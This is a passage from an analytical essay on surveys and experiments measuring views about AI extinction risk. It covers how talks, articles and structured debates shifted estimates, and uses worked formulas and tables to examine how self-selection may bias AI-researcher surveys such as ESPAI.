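The event had no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Outside events are unlikely to explain a change over a single hour. A bigger worry is that people answered the second time just after hearing a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone, so they could easily guess which way he hoped their answers would go. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and say that anonymous polling reduces it but can't eliminate it.

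Soares also had a stake in the outcome, because he co-wrote the book, spoke at the event and helped write up the results. The counts and ratios are consistent with each other, but his involvement is a reason for someone else to repeat the survey, preferably with a speaker who argues the opposite.

The organisers asked about prior exposure only after the event, so some attendees who were startled by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand. This could explain part of the difference between newcomers and well-read people, and even a few such attendees would matter. If three of the nine newcomers who moved up would have said "a moderate amount" before the talk, the share moving up would have been 50% among newcomers and 44% in the moderate group, instead of 60% and 39%. The share among people who had read a great deal would still be much lower.

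Forty people answered before the talk but not after it, and some of them may have left unimpressed. If all 40 had answered again and given the same estimates, the share of people who raised their estimates would have been 22% instead of 33%.

There was also no later survey to show whether any increase in people's estimates lasted more than a few days.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts' estimates shifted because people who know the subject may engage better with the objections in the moderated conversation, such as the one about language models learning from human data. This is possible, but only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, each by about one range, and Kestin and Soares call the finding tentative. None of the experts raised their estimates, but if they were exactly as likely to do so as people who had read a great deal, this would still happen by chance about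 one time in twelve.

Well-read people had already heard most of what Soares said, so they would probably change their estimates less whether or not the arguments are good. If the arguments raised their estimates years ago, their "before" answers already include that increase. Their stable estimates at the event therefore don't show that the arguments never affected them.

### Articles, videos and headlines

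The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of these risks, ran similar before-and-after surveys with news items. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first, in which Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online and gave each group of 50 one of ten articles or videos, including a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warning and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

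A second round in April 2023 tested seven items on 350 Americans. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news*, the average estimate rose after every item. It rose by 11 points after an article by Yudkowsky in Time, and by about 4 points each after a Fox News article and another piece in Time. Items from sources that participants trusted tended to have a larger effect. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

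Most of these participants were probably new to the subject, since only about 7% in the first round and 12% in the second named AI when the Observatory first asked them what could cause human extinction. Like the Harvard audience, they answered the same question before and after a warning, and no comparison group read something unrelated, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the warning's content. Estimates rose by an average of 6.8 points in the first study, about the same as the Harvard audience's 6.4, although the Harvard audience spent an hour on the subject and heard objections.

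The Observatory's other measure is harder to interpret. It counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction after the item than before, which 40% did on average in the first study. But it counted anyone who ranked AI lower as showing no effect, so even random changes in people's rankings would appear as increased awareness. The average percentages don't have this problem, because they include both rises and falls.

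In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment from a master's dissertation at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained how powerful AI could cause catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused only on the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

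The frightening article raised ratings the most. The share of its readers who answered "extremely low" was a third of the control group's, and 9% answered "extremely high", against 2% in the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people against 6. The study compared people who read different things, so nobody was prompted to revise an earlier answer. This makes it better evidence than the before-and-after studies that a short text can raise people's ratings.

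It is less clear that fear itself caused the change. Johanna found that readers considered the frightening article less credible, yet it changed their ratings the most, which suggests that emotion matters. But the hopeful article also contained different information, and reading that researchers are making progress on safety is a good reason to give a lower rating. The study used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between them could also be responsible, as a commenter noted. Johanna urges caution about the results because the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

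Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments (with plans fixed publicly in advance) with 10,800 participants in total. People saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, the existential-risk headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about current harms.

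A headline has room to say that somebody considers AI an existential danger, but not to explain an argument such as instrumental convergence. So readers can become more concerned without learning the reasons for concern. When concern rises after a longer article or a talk, the cause may also be learning that somebody is worried, rather than the arguments themselves.

### What happened when AI experts read the arguments

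Field tested whether short readings change the views of people who already work with AI. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements about AI before and after reading, including one on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Stuart Russell's "Myths and Moonshine" summarises the alignment problem, Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is mainly about the dangers of other technologies, and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a vivid near-term scenario. The fourth text, used as the baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

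Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the different texts produced similar reactions. Field takes this as evidence that experts hold robust worldviews, and adds that they may be defensive.

Field's experiment would probably have missed an effect as large as Harvard's, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Answers to the "overstated" statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. If a person's answers before and after correlate at about 0.8 (a reasonable guess for answers given minutes apart), a comparison between one text and the baseline would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. That is equivalent to more than half of the readers moving a full step in the same direction. At Harvard, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down, a net movement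 of about a quarter of a step per person if most of them moved one range. Field's survey also didn't ask for probabilities.

The respondents' comments suggest that some of them had reasons for resisting the arguments. Two respondents quoted by Field objected to extrapolating from past trends, and one of them pointed out that continuing Moore's law indefinitely would eventually require impossibly small transistors. Another complained that the text offered no evidence, just "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Someone who thinks an argument has a gap can remain unconvinced without being defensive, and rereading the argument won't fill the gap.

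### Two months of argument between sceptics and the concerned

The 2022 forecasting tournament gave people much more time, running from June to October, and rewarded participants for sharing arguments that persuaded others. Yet *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" among the 169 forecasters, and the superforecasters and AI experts remained far apart on the risk of extinction.

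Critics thought the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes a participant who felt that persuasion efforts were spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers had asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them.

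Before those criticisms appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a more focused test, a structured debate about AI alone, in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They chose another 11 participants, mostly on the advice of the project's funder, whom they expected to be concerned and to put the risk above 10%. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century may be decisive and questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

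Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition, narrower than ESPAI's, covered extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy or the human population tiny for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

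The sceptics didn't clearly move in either direction. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typo. Almost all of the narrowing came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

Six participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, which by the method that gave 512:1 at Harvard is 2⁶, or 64:1, in favour of a downward trend. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for reasons, three of the six cited the response of politicians and the public to AI risk, which had been stronger than they expected in the months after GPT-4 came out. One of the three had also been thinking harder about regulation, so the debate may have contributed. Another had come to think that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it, which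 isn't necessarily a more optimistic view. One gave no reason. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, about how often other species died out after humans appeared. So estimates can shift consistently during an event for reasons that have little to do with what people heard there, and at Harvard nobody asked the people whose estimates changed why they had changed them.

#### Understanding without agreement

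The debate also bears on Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics named the speed of progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the incentives for developers to be careless, which closely matched the concerned group's list. The concerned group knew that the sceptics found it implausible that so many things would go wrong in a row, and hard to see how anything could kill every human. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply. But these sceptics knew the case for concern better than most people who call themselves familiar with it, and their median estimate was still 0.12%.

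Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups differed in what they accepted as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics mostly didn't, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The sceptics also expected change to be slow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The two groups' median estimates of the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. *If Anyone Builds It* would give such a sceptic little new to argue with, because the dispute is more about how soon the danger could arrive and whether to trust long chains of reasoning than about whether the danger exists.

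*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It attributes most of the disagreement to different causal models, forecasts and ideas of what intelligence is, not to different moral values.

Small shifts in belief are common when opponents work together, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with people they disagreed with. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either. By that standard, the 22 people in the AI debate don't seem unusually reluctant to change their minds.

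There is also a mathematical reason why a sceptic's estimate should rarely jump. Someone's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If $q$ is the chance that a person now at 0.1% will later be at 1% or more, then

$$0.1\% \ge q \times 1\%, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le 10\%$$

Rosenberg and colleagues make this point about the sceptics' forecasts. A sceptic who thought it more likely than that would be inconsistent and should raise their estimate now.

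### Is it learning or compliance?

The same rule makes the change in newcomers' estimates more puzzling. Someone who buys a ticket for a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* knows which way the speaker will argue. If she can predict that she will come home more worried, she should already be more worried. In the Observatory's second study, the average estimate rose after all seven items, which came from very different sources. That is harder to attribute to luck than a rise after a single talk, which might have been more convincing than its audience expected.

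The first answers may have been too low. Most people in those studies had probably never considered the question, and they guessed in a few seconds without having heard the arguments. If so, estimates rose because people learned from the arguments. The second answers may also have been too high, because people had just heard a one-sided case or wanted to be agreeable. Both probably happened, and the averages don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

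The audience's average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had heard a little about the subject before. People whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares argue that these changes are signs of learning and genuine belief updating. The changes are evidence against people having raised their estimates purely out of politeness, since they had no need to claim more confidence as well. But they don't show that people had good reasons for updating. A fluent speaker can make listeners feel sure of a weak argument, and an hour on one side's case, even with objections, is a modest basis for greater confidence.

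Newcomers seem to change their estimates more than informed people do. The Harvard results suggest this, as does the contrast between the media studies and the results for Field's experts and the debate's sceptics. However, the studies also differed in their conditions. The newcomers mostly saw a single warning and answered again within minutes, while the debate's participants heard the strongest case on both sides, had weeks to think of replies and had to explain their numbers to people who disagreed. Some of the newcomers' larger change may be due to these easier conditions. The comparison within the Harvard audience avoids this problem because everyone heard the same talk, but it depends on exposure ratings that people gave afterwards.

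None of these before-and-after studies measured how long the effect lasts. That would be useful to know, because a rise caused by politeness should disappear once the speaker has gone. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held for AI, a news item would leave the average estimate about three points higher, at around 17% instead of 13.5%.

People can also sincerely change their estimates because they trust someone, without learning the argument themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative signs for each group would be whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. They think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new information. A newcomer at Harvard might have reasoned the same way, and raised her estimate because the president of a research institute,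 who has studied the matter for years, was so worried. That can be sensible, but her higher estimate would then mostly repeat his opinion, so their two survey answers would not come from two people who had each checked the argument.

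## Who takes part, and how far can self-selection move the result?

In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of the AI researchers who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but about 85% of those invited never answered. If worried researchers were more willing to reply, the share among everyone invited could be only about half, though it is very unlikely to be a small minority. It depends on how much more willing they were, and simple arithmetic can set limits on it.

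### How willingness to answer changes a percentage

Call researchers "concerned" if they would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Let $p$ be the concerned share of everyone invited, $s$ their share of respondents, and $r_c$ and $r_u$ the response rates of concerned and unconcerned people. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_c}{r_u}$$

The odds that a respondent is concerned equal the odds that an invited person is concerned, multiplied by the ratio of the concerned group's response rate to the unconcerned group's. The overall response rate isn't part of the calculation. If both groups are equally likely to reply, the ratio is 1 and the survey is right on average, whether 5% or 95% of people answer.

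A split of 58% to 42% gives odds of 1.38. The table shows the response rates that would be needed for the real share to be lower, given that 15% replied overall.

| True share concerned | Ratio of response rates | Concerned who replied | Unconcerned who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 1.38 | 17.4% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 2.07 | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 3.22 | 29% | 9% |
| 20% | 5.52 | 43.5% | 7.9% |
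| 10% | 12.4 | 87% | 7% |

At a ratio of 1.38, the population splits evenly and the median is right at the edge of 5%. At any higher ratio, the median drops to whatever the next most worried researchers would have answered, perhaps 2% or 1%. The true share who would answer 5% or more can't be much below 9%, because 58% of the 15% who replied is 8.7% of everyone invited.

A bigger sample wouldn't correct for self-selection. With 2,704 answers, chance moves the 58% by only about two points either way, but a ratio of 1.38 moves it by eight.

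#### Is a ratio of 1.38 plausible? Is 5.5?

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so everyone else must have been at least 1.6 times as likely as they were to reply. By the same reasoning, men were at least 1.5 times as likely to reply as women. If work sector and gender can produce response-rate ratios above 1.38, opinions about the future of AI could well do so in a survey on that subject.

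A ratio of 5.5 would require much stronger self-selection, like that at the Harvard event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023. If the attendees came from a population with the voters' opinions, people who agreed were about 5.7 times as likely to be in the final sample as those who didn't. (Opinions may have changed between 2023 and 2026, so the real ratio could be lower.) But the attendees chose to spend an evening at a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ESPAI's recipients got an email offering $50 for answering questions about AI progress, which seems unlikely to attract concerned people nearly as selectively.

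The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is therefore fragile, as are the exact median and its doubling for extinction or disempowerment between 2023 and 2024. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If they were 4% more likely to reply than everyone else, the population was evenly split. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general version of the question gave at least 10%, and the median would also have been 10% if such people had been 11% less likely to reply. The true median could have been 5% in both years, or 10% in both.

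It is much safer to conclude that the worry extends well beyond a small circle. About 1,560 people who had published at leading AI venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and nonresponse can't change that count. It is also safe to conclude that opinions vary widely, because no plausible difference in response rates between the very worried and the dismissive would eliminate either group.

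### Three researchers and an invitation

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

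If many sceptics did what Dietterich did, the survey overstates concern. Van Erven's regret doesn't bias the result, because his answers are in the data. Mitchell's reason for not replying has nothing to do with extinction, so people like her lower the response rate without necessarily changing the result. She also suspected that busy senior people would be missing, and Grace and colleagues did find that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as invited researchers in general. This probably had little effect on the risk estimates, because the highly cited people who replied were about as concerned as the other respondents.

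Mitchell also objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. Even if everyone had replied, it would have covered only authors at six venues, and specialists in AI's social effects may see the risks differently.

#### How many people declined because of the subject?

In 2023, 15% of those who opened the survey (492 people) left without answering anything. If none of them was concerned, including them would reduce the concerned share from 58% to 49%. That is the worst case for this group, and probably far from the truth. Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that people could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Many of the 492 probably left before reaching that page.

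People who recognised the survey and deleted the email are harder to count. In 2024 AI Impacts gave recipients a link to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 people used it. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, for example that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of systemic problems. Grace thinks reasons like these could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she considers that unlikely.

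Suppose that 10% of non-respondents did stay away for such reasons, that none of them was concerned, and that everyone else who didn't reply resembled the respondents. The concerned share would then be

$$(1 - 0.85 \times 0.10) \times 58\% \approx 53\%$$

If the proportion were two in twelve, as in the small poll, the result would be just under 50%. Twelve answers are too few to distinguish between these cases. Even if the twelve were a random sample, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

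### How good are AI Impacts' replies?

The invitation followed good practice by calling the subject "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risk. Recipients did see some of the researchers' names and affiliations, along with links to earlier, widely publicized rounds, though Grace says the linked pages didn't feature extinction prominently. In 2022 she also sent the survey with different logos, including MIRI's and Oxford's, and response rates were about the same.

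She says this was not a careful experiment. MIRI's logo might also attract worried researchers and put off equally many sceptics, which would make the answers much more pessimistic without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers people gave under each logo would be more useful.

Critics have called the 15% response rate low, and AI Impacts replies that it is normal. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This is a fair defence of the team's effort, but it doesn't address bias, because a survey with a typical response rate can have any of the ratios in the table above.

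Payment is a better defence because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply. In a 2023 pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Fifty dollars presumably means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a large technology company, which might be one reason so few people in industry replied. However, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia.

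#### Finishing the survey

Critics have also suggested that sceptics quit when they reached the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, so this can't have mattered much. Grace works out the worst case in AI Impacts' FAQ. If the least concerned 5% had all quit before the end, and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. (In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished, so the defence is a good deal weaker for that round.)

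She also argues that if few people quit on seeing such questions, few are likely to have stayed away because they expected them. That doesn't follow so easily, because people halfway through a survey have already spent time on it and have $50 to collect, while deleting an email takes almost no effort. Van Erven, for example, disliked the questions but answered them anyway.

#### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

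Grace reports in the FAQ that women took part at about 66% of the base rate, and people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia at 84%. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up about a tenth of the researchers. Respondents with Asian degrees gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment than those from Europe and North America. Grace concludes that a sample with the right share of Asian-educated respondents would give a higher estimate of risk, whereas critics fear that self-selection inflates the estimate.

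Her conclusion about Asia depends on which group the 84% describes, and her two accounts differ on this. The journal article gives the figure for "people in Asia", whereas the FAQ gives it for people who studied there. Opinions varied by where respondents studied, so if the 84% refers to where people live now, it isn't clear that the sample has too few people with Asian degrees.

Checks like these are worth doing, and few surveys of AI researchers include them. But they can only reveal differences in things the team could look up. Two men of the same age at the same university, with similar citation counts, may hold opposite views about AI, and only one of them may answer surveys about it.

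#### People who had hardly thought about it

The median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is AI Impacts' best evidence that enthusiasts did not drive the result, because such respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a cause.

Another check gives a similar answer. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about these impacts "a great deal", the option that described them as a particular interest. Grace uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety specialists, who are probably more likely to reply. A handful of people even wrote in to make sure that safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. Suppose that every one of the 10.3% was concerned, and remove them all. The concerned share among the remaining respondents is then

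$$\frac{57.8 - 10.3}{100 - 10.3} \approx 53\%$$

which is still a majority.

Both checks cover only people who answered, so neither can show what the non-respondents think. If researchers who have given the subject little thought tend to answer when they feel uneasy about AI and ignore the survey when they find the topic silly, the median among respondents who have thought little will be too high as well. The checks also miss people like Dietterich, who know the subject and stay away because of what they think of it. AI Impacts has therefore shown that enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median, but not that sceptics were as likely to reply as everyone else.

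#### Questions and funders

Dietterich also objected that some questions require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. This objection is reasonable for the question on long-run outcomes, but the question about extinction or disempowerment does not require that assumption, and the median answer to its general version was also 5%.

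Open Philanthropy, which promotes effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Some researchers told Scientific American that ties to effective altruism may have influenced how AI Impacts framed the questions. Grace responds in the FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias if the aim were to create it. She also told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

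I̶t̶ is easy to believe that nobody bent the numbers.

 

Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data, so outsiders can check the results. Funders can still influence which surveys exist. Surveys about extinction may be easy to fund because some donors care a great deal about it, and a donor with other priorities might have paid for four rounds of questions about surveillance or jobs instead. Funders' choices affect which opinions the public hears about, but they don't make the answers about extinction wrong.

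### Other samples, from better to worse recruitment

Most other surveys in this field have a weaker claim to represent AI researchers. The University College London survey, in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry, is larger than the 2023 ESPAI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as probably the largest ever conducted, with more than 4,000 participants. The team did the fieldwork in summer 2024 (first report, *Visions, values, voices*, 2025).

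Grace puts that survey's response rate at 4%, which would mean about 100,000 invitations. She also objects that the team didn't choose its population transparently and seems to have excluded 20% of completed surveys. She runs a competing survey, so her criticisms are worth checking, but a 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias.

Even so, the formula shows that the main finding about existential risk is fairly robust to self-selection. About 3.4% of the answers mentioned this risk. For the true share to be 10%, people who would have mentioned it would have to be only a third as likely to reply as everyone else.

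Field calls his response rate of about 10% uncertain, because not everyone learned of the survey by email. People read in the consent form that the survey would assess their familiarity with "AI and AI safety concepts", and that they would read an excerpt from "an AI threat model or related material". Anyone who found AI safety tiresome could leave at that point. Field acknowledges that interested experts may have been more likely to respond, and tries to reduce the problem by reporting academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately. This keeps safety researchers' answers from distorting the academics' average, but it can't correct for self-selection among the academics.

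| Sample | How people got into it | Share who answered |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts emailed every author at six venues whose address it could find | 15% |
| UCL, 2024 | The team emailed a very large list of its own | 4% |
| Field | Conference authors, doctoral students, personal contacts and one safety fellowship | About 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Hand-picked staff of organisations that work on long-term AI risk | 38% |
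| Harvard audience, 2026 | People chose to attend a talk on AI and extinction | About 72% of those in the room, before the talk |
| Online community polls | Anyone who sees the link | Unknown |

Response rates get higher towards the bottom of the table because people are more willing to answer questions about a subject they already care about. The Harvard rate is high, but the important selection happened earlier, when people decided whether to attend the talk. The organisers publicised it mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list, and most people on those lists presumably didn't come.

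#### Why a high response rate doesn't rescue a selected list

When somebody compiles a list first, the formula needs another factor:

$$\text{odds among respondents} = \text{odds in the population} \times \frac{\text{listing rate, concerned}}{\text{listing rate, unconcerned}} \times \frac{r_c}{r_u}$$

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 researchers are concerned. A surveyor's list includes 100 of them and 20 of the other 8,000, so concerned people are 20 times as likely to be on it. If all 120 reply, the response rate is 100%, but 83% of respondents are concerned, compared with 20% of all researchers.

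Bensinger's list suits the narrower question of what people at organisations working on long-term AI risk think, and the 38% response rate is an advantage there. Even so, the mix of organisations affects the result. Of the 27 respondents who named an employer, five worked at MIRI. On his question about AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended, the median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among those who named another employer.

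Another survey of people in the same small field had 75 respondents, only one of whom gave MIRI as an employer. Its median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though it counted misuse as well as accidents. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the list of people surveyed can't explain the whole gap between 10% and Bensinger's 30%. Still, the gap is a reason to specify which researchers were surveyed when quoting "what AI safety researchers think".

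An open poll in an online community is worse still, because nobody knows how many people saw the link and didn't respond. Nobody can therefore calculate a response rate or compare respondents with non-respondents. Some people may vote twice, and a popular post elsewhere can bring in many voters who share an opinion. A community can learn something about its active members from such a poll, but little about anyone else.

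### Selection can create a link, or hide one

Self-selection can also distort the relationship between two answers. Knowing the arguments and being worried could both make someone more likely to take part, which could skew a survey's results on whether people who know the arguments are more worried. Statisticians call this collider bias.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 200 are familiar with the arguments and 300 are concerned. Familiarity and concern are unrelated, so 30% of familiar people are concerned, as are 30% of the rest. The table shows who replies under two response patterns. In the first, the response rate is 40% for people who are both familiar and concerned, and 10% for everyone else. In the second, it is 20% for people who are familiar, concerned or both, and 5% for those who are neither.

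| | Everyone | Those who are both reply most | Those who are neither reply least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and concerned | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| Familiar only | 140 | 14 | 28 |
| Concerned only | 240 | 24 | 48 |
| Neither | 560 | 56 | 28 |
| **Concerned, among the familiar** | 30% | 63% | 30% |
| **Concerned, among the rest** | 30% | 30% | 63% |

When people who are both familiar with the subject and concerned about it reply most, familiar respondents look twice as likely to be concerned. When people who are neither reply least, familiarity seems to make people less concerned. In the second case, everyone who replies at the higher rate is familiar, concerned or both, so a respondent who doesn't know the arguments has probably replied because she is concerned, while someone who does know them may have replied only because she knows them.

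The size of the distortion depends on all four response rates. Write $r_{fc}$ for people who are familiar and concerned, $r_f$ and $r_c$ for those who are only one of these, and $r_0$ for those who are neither. The odds ratio compares the odds of concern among familiar people with the odds among the rest, and selection multiplies it by

$$\frac{r_{fc} \times r_0}{r_f \times r_c}$$

This factor is 4 in the first pattern and ¼ in the second. It can also be exactly 1 even when both characteristics affect who replies. If familiarity and concern each double the chance of replying, and the reply rate is 10% for people with neither characteristic, it is 20% for people with only one and 40% for people with both. Then 46% of familiar respondents are concerned, and so are 46% of the rest. The survey overstates concern, since the true figure is 30%, but it correctly shows no link between familiarity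 and concern.

Field's survey resembles the first pattern, because he sent it to a fellowship of safety researchers, who are both familiar with the subject and concerned about it. In the invented example, selection alone produces a correlation of about 0.32 between familiarity and concern, stronger than the 0.23 Field found for instrumental convergence. His survey therefore can't rule out that selection produced the link, though the example doesn't prove that it did.

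The Harvard audience may be closer to the second pattern. People who knew the arguments or worried about AI had a reason to come, and people who did neither probably stayed at home. If knowledgeable people are more worried, this selection could have hidden it, which is another reason to give little weight to the lack of a correlation before the talk.

ESPAI is less exposed to self-selection, because most recipients didn't know what the survey would ask. But the link it found between familiarity and pessimism is modest, so a modest amount of self-selection could create it. A selection factor of about 1.35 would produce the whole seven-point gap in pessimism between respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought little. The people who wrote in on behalf of safety-minded colleagues suggest one way this selection could happen.

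### What would reduce the problem

The most thorough remedy is a standing panel. Surveyors would choose researchers at random from a complete list, work hard to persuade them to join, and then question them regularly on many subjects. People would decide whether to join before knowing that a particular questionnaire was about extinction. A panel is expensive, though, and members drop out over time, so surveyors would have to keep recruiting.

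Weighting is cheaper. Each respondent counts in proportion to

$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of respondents}}$$

so that members of an underrepresented group count for more. Suppose that women are 10% of researchers but 6.6% of respondents, and that 40% of them are concerned, a figure invented for the example. Each woman would then count about one and a half times, and the overall share of concerned respondents would fall from 58% to just over 57%.

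The correction is small because the group is small. Weighting by industry would also barely change the median, which was the same in industry and academia. Weighting works only if respondents in each group hold the same opinions as non-respondents in that group. Concern about AI is the characteristic that matters most, but nobody can weight by it because nobody knows how concerned non-respondents are.

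Surveyors can learn about non-respondents only by getting answers from some of them. They could pick 300 at random and pursue them by phone or at conferences with a single question. If $R$ is the original response rate, the combined estimate is

$$p = R \times s_{\text{respondents}} + (1-R) \times s_{\text{non-respondents}}$$

If 45% of the 200 people who answered were concerned, the estimate for all researchers would be $0.15 \times 58\% + 0.85 \times 45\% \approx 47\%$. With only 200 answers, chance error would be about six points either way, compared with two for ESPAI. The new estimate would still be more trustworthy, because it would cover the 85% of researchers missing from the current survey. Some of the 300 would refuse again, so a little self-selection would remain.

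Inviting fewer people and paying them more is probably the easiest improvement to try. A commenter in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* estimated that AI Impacts had spent $138,000 paying respondents. The commenter suggested instead inviting 4,000 people at random and offering them, for example, $100 each. The same money would pay for 1,380 answers, a response rate of about 35%. If 58% of those respondents were concerned, the lowest possible share of concerned people among everyone invited would be 20% instead of 9%, and chance error would rise only from about two points to just under three.

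Nobody knows whether $100 would persuade 35% of researchers to take part. Grace lists paying some respondents much more as something AI Impacts could do. If the better-paid group replied more often and gave lower estimates, the ordinary sample would be more worried than researchers in general. If its answers were the same, critics would have less reason to suspect that the 85% who did not reply think differently.

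Neutral invitations take little extra effort. An institution with no known position on AI risk could send emails that leave out links to earlier results and describe a survey that actually covers many subjects. Researchers still have to tell people what they are agreeing to, so they can't hide the topic entirely. But they can mention AI risk in a random half of the emails and compare the answers from the two halves to measure how much the mention affects the results.

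## Do these answers tell us anything about the risk itself?

Even if every AI researcher answered honestly, the median would be weak evidence of how likely AI is to end humanity. Researchers' forecasts of when machines will match people differ by decades, nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and thousands of people can make the same mistake. The answers do disprove some claims about the field, though, and forecasters now have a checkable record on short-range questions.

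### Forecasts that contradict each other

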